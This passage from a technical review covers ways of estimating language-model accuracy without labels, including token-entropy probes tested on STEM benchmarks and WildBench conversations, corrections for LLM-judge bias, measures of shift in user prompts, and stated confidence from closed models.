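1. At every token of an answer, record the probabilities of the 20 most likely next tokens.
2. Compute their entropy, -Σ p ln p, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability.
3. Summarise the answer's entropies in up to 17 numbers.
4. Train a small classifier on labelled source answers to predict from these numbers whether an answer is right.
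5. Average the classifier's predictions over all the answers in a target slice.

If the three most likely tokens have probabilities of 97%, 2% and 1%, the entropy is about 0.15. If the probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25%, it is about 1.08. Leaving out the rest of the vocabulary makes little difference. For Phi-3.5-mini, using every token typically changed the AUROC of a summary number by about 0.002.

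Ten of the 17 numbers, such as the mean, maximum and 10th percentile, describe how the entropies are distributed over the answer. The others include the total entropy and the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. No single number was best everywhere. On MATH, the 10th percentile had the highest AUROC for Phi-3.5-mini (0.82), and the total entropy had the highest for GPT-OSS 20B (0.91).

### Ten science and mathematics benchmarks

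The first experiment used nine open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters and ten benchmarks, from school word problems (GSM8K) to olympiad problems (OlympiadBench) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Another language model labeled each final answer as correct or incorrect by comparing it with the benchmark's reference answer. Manual grading matched 99% of the 1,000 labels checked. The researchers trained probes on all 385 groups of one to four benchmarks and estimated accuracy on the benchmarks left out. They also varied the classifier and the subset of the 17 numbers, for a total of more than 160,000 configurations.

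Two training pairs were chosen in advance. One pairs an easy benchmark with a hard one, and the other pairs two benchmarks of medium difficulty. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) and the Pearson correlation (r) between estimated and true accuracy.

| Model | GSM8K and OlympiadBench, MAE / r | MATH and SciBench, MAE / r |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.03 / 0.99 | 0.09 / 0.99 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.07 / 0.98 | 0.12 / 0.94 |
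| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 / 0.98 | 0.13 / 0.98 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.08 / 0.97 | 0.13 / 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.08 / 0.97 | 0.13 / 0.98 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.08 / 0.93 | 0.13 / 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 / 0.98 | 0.14 / 0.98 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.13 / 0.90 | 0.17 / 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.15 / 0.83 | 0.19 / 0.94 |

For Phi-3.5-mini, the error triples between the two columns while the correlation stays at 0.99. For GPT-OSS 20B, the middling pair gives both higher correlation and higher error, so a developer who chose training data by correlation would get less accurate estimates. At a true accuracy of 60%, an estimate with an MAE of 0.15 is only about as accurate as one based on seven labelled answers.

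The mixed pair probably works better because it gives the probe examples of both success on easy questions and failure on hard ones. The classifier here is a random forest, so its predictions can't go beyond the success rates in its training data.

The mixed pair also happened to have the lowest median error of all 45 possible pairs, so the first column shows roughly the lowest error possible with two training benchmarks. With a single training benchmark, the median MAE ranged from 0.20 to 0.27 depending on the model, and with four it ranged from 0.06 to 0.16. The worst groups contained only hard benchmarks. The models were right about 11% of the time on LiveMathBench, and training on it alone gave a median error of 0.27.

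The benchmarks differ so much in difficulty that a probe can achieve a high correlation by roughly telling hard questions from easy ones. Average accuracy was 11% on LiveMathBench and more than 64% on GSM8K. One of the "unseen" benchmarks, GSM-Symbolic, consists of GSM8K problems with altered names and numbers, so it is a mild shift for a probe trained on GSM8K. The results also lack a comparison with guessing the average training accuracy, the baseline that nearly matched trained predictors in tests by Fu and colleagues.

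The researchers compared the probe with ATC, which counts the answers on the confident side of a threshold. ATC applied to an answer's maximum entropy had a median MAE of 0.08 over all training groups and models, against 0.13 for the flexible probe. With the mixed pair, both had 0.09. ATC needs the same source labels but sets only one threshold, so it has less room to overfit to the training benchmarks. The comparison favours ATC somewhat, because maximum entropy was the best of 17 versions. ATC applied to the average log-probability, an equally natural choice, had a median MAE of 0.17. The flexible probe's classifier, calibration and inputs mattered less than its training data. The best and worst choices of these differed by only about 0.035 in median MAE.

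### Good averages from poor single predictions

The R² between the error of a slice estimate and the probe's AUROC on that slice was 0.005 for the mixed pair and 0.097 for the middling pair. Some slice estimates were close even where the probe barely beat chance on individual answers.

Two things make this possible. First, independent errors cancel when averaged. If the predictions for single answers scatter around the right average with a standard deviation of 0.3, the mean of 1,000 of them has a standard deviation of 0.3/√1,000, or about 0.01. Second, entropy can differ between benchmarks even if it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within each benchmark. Suppose every answer on an easy benchmark has an entropy near 0.2 and 90% are right, while every answer on a hard benchmark has an entropy near 0.6 and 30% are right. A probe that predicts 90% for each easy answer and 30%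 for each hard one gets both accuracies exactly right. Its AUROC is 0.5 on each benchmark, and 0.81 when the two are mixed in equal numbers.

GPT-OSS 20B's total entropy separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUROC of 0.91 on MATH and 0.90 on OlympiadBench, but its accuracy estimates with the mixed pair were the worst of the nine models. The limit of 2,048 tokens per answer may have contributed, since a reasoning model can reach it before finishing a hard problem, and a truncated answer is weak evidence of how entropy and correctness relate in general.

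Averaging can't remove an error that affects a whole slice in the same direction. If answers on a new benchmark are twice as long for reasons unrelated to difficulty, their total entropy rises and the probe underestimates accuracy on all of them. A new prompt style or sampling temperature can have the same effect, and Memoli Buffa and Del Corro advise retraining the probe after such changes. Confident mistakes, like those of the Houston classifier on New York's friendly word, all push the estimate up.

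### Eleven categories of real conversation

The second experiment is closer to monitoring a chatbot. It used WildBench, a set of difficult prompts from real users, with about 1,300 conversation turns sorted into 11 categories. The same nine models answered, and GPT-5.4-Mini scored each response from 1 to 10. The probe learned to predict these scores on ten categories, then estimated the average score in the eleventh. GPT-5.4-Mini's scores on those ten categories served as the source labels, so no human graded the responses.

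Holding out a high-scoring category lowers the average of the ten that remain, so a probe that had learned nothing would tend to give the best categories the lowest estimates. To remove this effect, the researchers subtracted the training average from each prediction. The results show how well the probe orders and spaces the categories, but they don't include an MAE, so it is unknown how close the estimated scores were to the judge's.

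| Model | r on the STEM benchmarks, mixed pair | r on conversations (95% interval) | AUROC for the four worst categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.99 | 0.91 (0.68 to 0.98) | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.89 (0.63 to 0.97) | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.97 | 0.84 (0.49 to 0.96) | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.98 | 0.79 (0.37 to 0.94) | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.83 | 0.54 (-0.09 to 0.86) | 0.75 |
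| Qwen3 8B | 0.90 | 0.54 (-0.09 to 0.86) | 0.71 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.97 | 0.38 (-0.28 to 0.80) | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.93 | 0.22 (-0.44 to 0.72) | 0.50 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.98 | -0.22 (-0.72 to 0.44) | 0.25 |

The signal holds for four of the nine models. With only 11 categories, the intervals are wide, and the five weaker results are compatible with anything from no relation to a strong one. A strong correlation on the STEM benchmarks did not always carry over to the conversations. Ministral 3 3B's correlation fell from 0.98 to -0.22. A developer would have to test the probe on each model and each kind of traffic, which requires scored conversations.

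Although the judge's prompt tends to favour long answers, the probe doesn't seem to have been measuring only length. Length alone had a correlation of 0.13 for Phi-3.5-mini, and adding it to the probe changed the correlation by at most 0.01 for the four successful models. For Llama, though, length alone had a correlation of 0.75.

The relation between entropy and quality also seems to reverse between the STEM benchmarks and the conversations. On the benchmarks, high entropy went with wrong answers. In the conversations, categories with higher entropy tended to get higher scores from the judge, with a correlation of +0.91 for Phi-3.5-mini and similar values for the two Gemma models. A plausible reason is that creative writing allows more good next words than a mathematical question and is harder to get wrong. If so, the probe's estimates partly reflect the kind of task in a category. That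 may be enough to find weak categories, but it might miss a model getting worse at one kind of task over time, which the experiment didn't test. If the relation does reverse, a probe trained on STEM answers could well rank the conversation categories backwards.

### A model judge in place of labels

A correlation of 0.91 in this experiment is a correlation with the scores of one judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, an analysis from late 2025, works out how far a judge's verdicts can be from the truth when it marks answers as right or wrong. Let θ be the true accuracy, q₁ the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Then:

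share accepted = θ × q₁ + (1 - θ) × (1 - q₀)

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, the judge's estimate is 54% for a slice with a true accuracy of 40%, and 78% for one with a true accuracy of 80%. The judge overestimates accuracy on slices below 75% and underestimates it on those above. The real gap of 40 points shrinks to 24, but the slices stay in the same order as long as q₁ and q₀ are the same in both.

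If people label a sample, the developer can estimate q₁ and q₀ and correct the judge's figure in the same way as a probe's average score:

θ = (share accepted + q₀ - 1) / (q₀ + q₁ - 1)

A common alternative is to add the average difference between human and judge labels to the judge's figure. On the slice with 80% accuracy, the difference is 2 points. Adding 2 points on the slice with 40% accuracy gives 56%, which is 16 points too high. Unlike this alternative, the formula remains correct when accuracy changes between the labelled sample and the target, provided that q₁ and q₀ do not change.

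Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether q₁ and q₀ stay the same across two MMLU-Pro subjects, where the true answers are known. The quantity q₀ + q₁ - 1 is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When Gemma 4 31B judged the answers of Gemma 3 12B, this quantity was 0.64 in mathematics and 0.18 in biology. The judge's error rates therefore depended heavily on the subject, even though both models stayed the same.

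The judge's error rates also depended on which model's answers it was judging. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates widened that gap to 21.8 points, because the formula divides by a small number, which magnifies any mismatch. A different correction, which used separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 13 to 15 points.

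People who can label a sample might do better to estimate accuracy directly from those labels. The 2025 analysis proved the condition under which a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels on the target. If the true accuracy being estimated is 50%, a judge that is equally good at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones must be right at least 85% of the time, even if it can grade unlimited answers. None of seven judges met the condition on human preference votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous models, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences in 68% of comparisons.

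The WildBench judge gave scores from 1 to 10, so these formulas don't apply to it exactly, but the same problem arises. If GPT-5.4-Mini scores creative writing too high, a probe trained on its scores will learn to do the same, and the correlation will look excellent. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro acknowledge this and did not test the probe against human scores.

### How user prompts shift

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied shifts that occurred in real use, rather than shifts created artificially by sorting one set of conversations into categories. They took 479,000 English conversations from WildChat, a log of people using OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. Dividing these by period, type of user (early or late adopter, heavy or light user) and place gave 192 source-target pairs.

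For each pair, they fine-tuned one model on source conversations and another on conversations from the target. Both then answered 100 new target prompts, and GPT-4o chose the better response. They repeated this with Qwen2.5 7B and 14B and Llama 3 8B. They also measured each shift in four ways, none of which needs labels:

- MAUVE compares how often different kinds of prompt occur in the two sets, using the model's own representations. It is close to 1 for similar sets and close to 0 for very different ones.
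- The Δ-score is the chance that a random target prompt is at least as typical of the source as a random source prompt. It is 0.5 when there is no shift and lower when there is.
- Perplexity is high when the source-trained model predicts the target prompts badly.
- BLEU counts the short word sequences that the two sets share.

| Type of shift | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Source-trained model lost / won / tied |
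|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 44% / 37% / 16% |
| Between user groups | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 87% / 2% / 9% |
| Between places | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 88% / 1% / 9% |
| Random samples, no shift | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | Not tested |

Perplexity hardly changed under the shifts. It stayed close to its value for random samples and was slightly lower for user groups. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that the models were pretrained on so much text that they assigned a low probability to few prompts.

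The headline average loss of 73% is the share of comparisons that the source-trained model lost to a model trained on the target, averaged over the three types of shift. It doesn't measure how much quality fell, since a model can lose nearly every comparison by a small margin. When the shift was over time, the source-trained model lost 54% of the comparisons that were not ties, which is a modest disadvantage.

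The size of the shift, as measured by MAUVE, predicts losses within some types of shift but not across types. For shifts over time, both the shift and the loss rate grew with the number of months between training and use. Developers already know the number of months, so it isn't clear that MAUVE adds any information. For shifts between places, a model trained on prompts from Tokyo did better than most on prompts from California, where MAUVE was relatively high at 0.54. It still lost 77% of the comparisons, while shifts over time with the same average MAUVE had a loss rate of 44%. A developer who measured a MAUVE of 0.54 on new traffic therefore could not tell which loss rate to expect. Shifts between user groups were the smallest by MAUVE, but their losses were as heavy as those between places.

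Some of this contrast may come from the experimental design. In the comparisons over time, the rival model trained on all months up to the target month, including those used to train the source-trained model. In the other comparisons, the two models trained on separate groups of users or places. Heavy users also sent many prompts built from the same template, so a rival model trained on their prompts may have had near copies of the test prompts in its training data. And although the prompts were supposed to be in English, a sample prompt from Paris is in French, so language accounts for some of the difference between places.

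The study doesn't turn any of the four measures into a predicted loss rate, and a model judge again decides what counts as a loss. The models tested are also small and were fine-tuned on a few thousand conversations from one group. A large general model that has learned from many kinds of user might be affected much less, or might have different weaknesses.

### Closed frontier models

All models in the entropy experiments are open and have at most 20 billion parameters. The method often can't run on the strongest closed models because it needs token probabilities. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* that Anthropic's Claude has never returned them and that Google's Gemini stopped doing so with version 3.0 Pro. OpenAI cut the number of tokens it returns probabilities for from 20 in GPT-4.1 to 5 in GPT-5.2. Five may be enough to compute a useful entropy,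 but the published tests compared only 20 tokens with the whole vocabulary.

Developers can instead prompt a closed model to state its confidence, but how well this works varies by model and task. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time with a calibration error of 0.069, so its average confidence was within about 7 points of its accuracy. The older Claude Sonnet 4 had a calibration error of 0.169. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models as agents that search for answers. GPT-5.6-sol put almost all its answers in the highest confidence range, with an average of about 98%, but only 81 to 83% of those answers were right. Average confidence would overestimate its accuracy by about 16 points. Across models from six laboratories, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence above 80%.

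Prompt wording also affects calibration. Hsiao asked closed models to judge whether texts were faithful to their sources. When Hsiao added a warning that the model had been overconfident in the past and asked it to argue both sides, calibration error fell from 12.7 to 9.1 points for GPT-5.4 and from 13.1 to 11.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This method needs no labels, but the remaining error is large for an accuracy estimate.

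These figures mostly describe one dataset at a time, while monitoring depends on whether confidence tracks accuracy across slices of data. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) compared subject areas for 33 frontier models on MMLU. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers best in applied professional subjects and worst in formal reasoning and natural science. As the entropy results show, how well confidence separates individual answers doesn't determine how well average confidence would estimate accuracy.

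Another approach uses no output from the model under test. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the name of an AI system, a few public facts about it and some sample questions, then had it estimate the system's accuracy on a benchmark. On seven public benchmarks, the estimates explained 50 to 89% of the true differences between systems. But these benchmarks and systems all predated Claude's training cutoff, so its training text may have included many of the results. On eight benchmarks released later, estimates made without sample questions ranked the systems little better than sorting them by release date. Shan and colleagues report that an estimate is as accurate as grading four to eight of the system's answers, which means an average error of about 14 to 20 points when the true accuracy is 60%.

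Pham and colleagues' evaluator did much better on closed models, but only for database queries. No published test appears to have estimated a closed frontier model's accuracy on separate categories of real conversations and checked the estimates against human labels. The companies that run these models could run such a test most easily, because they have both the conversations and the token probabilities.
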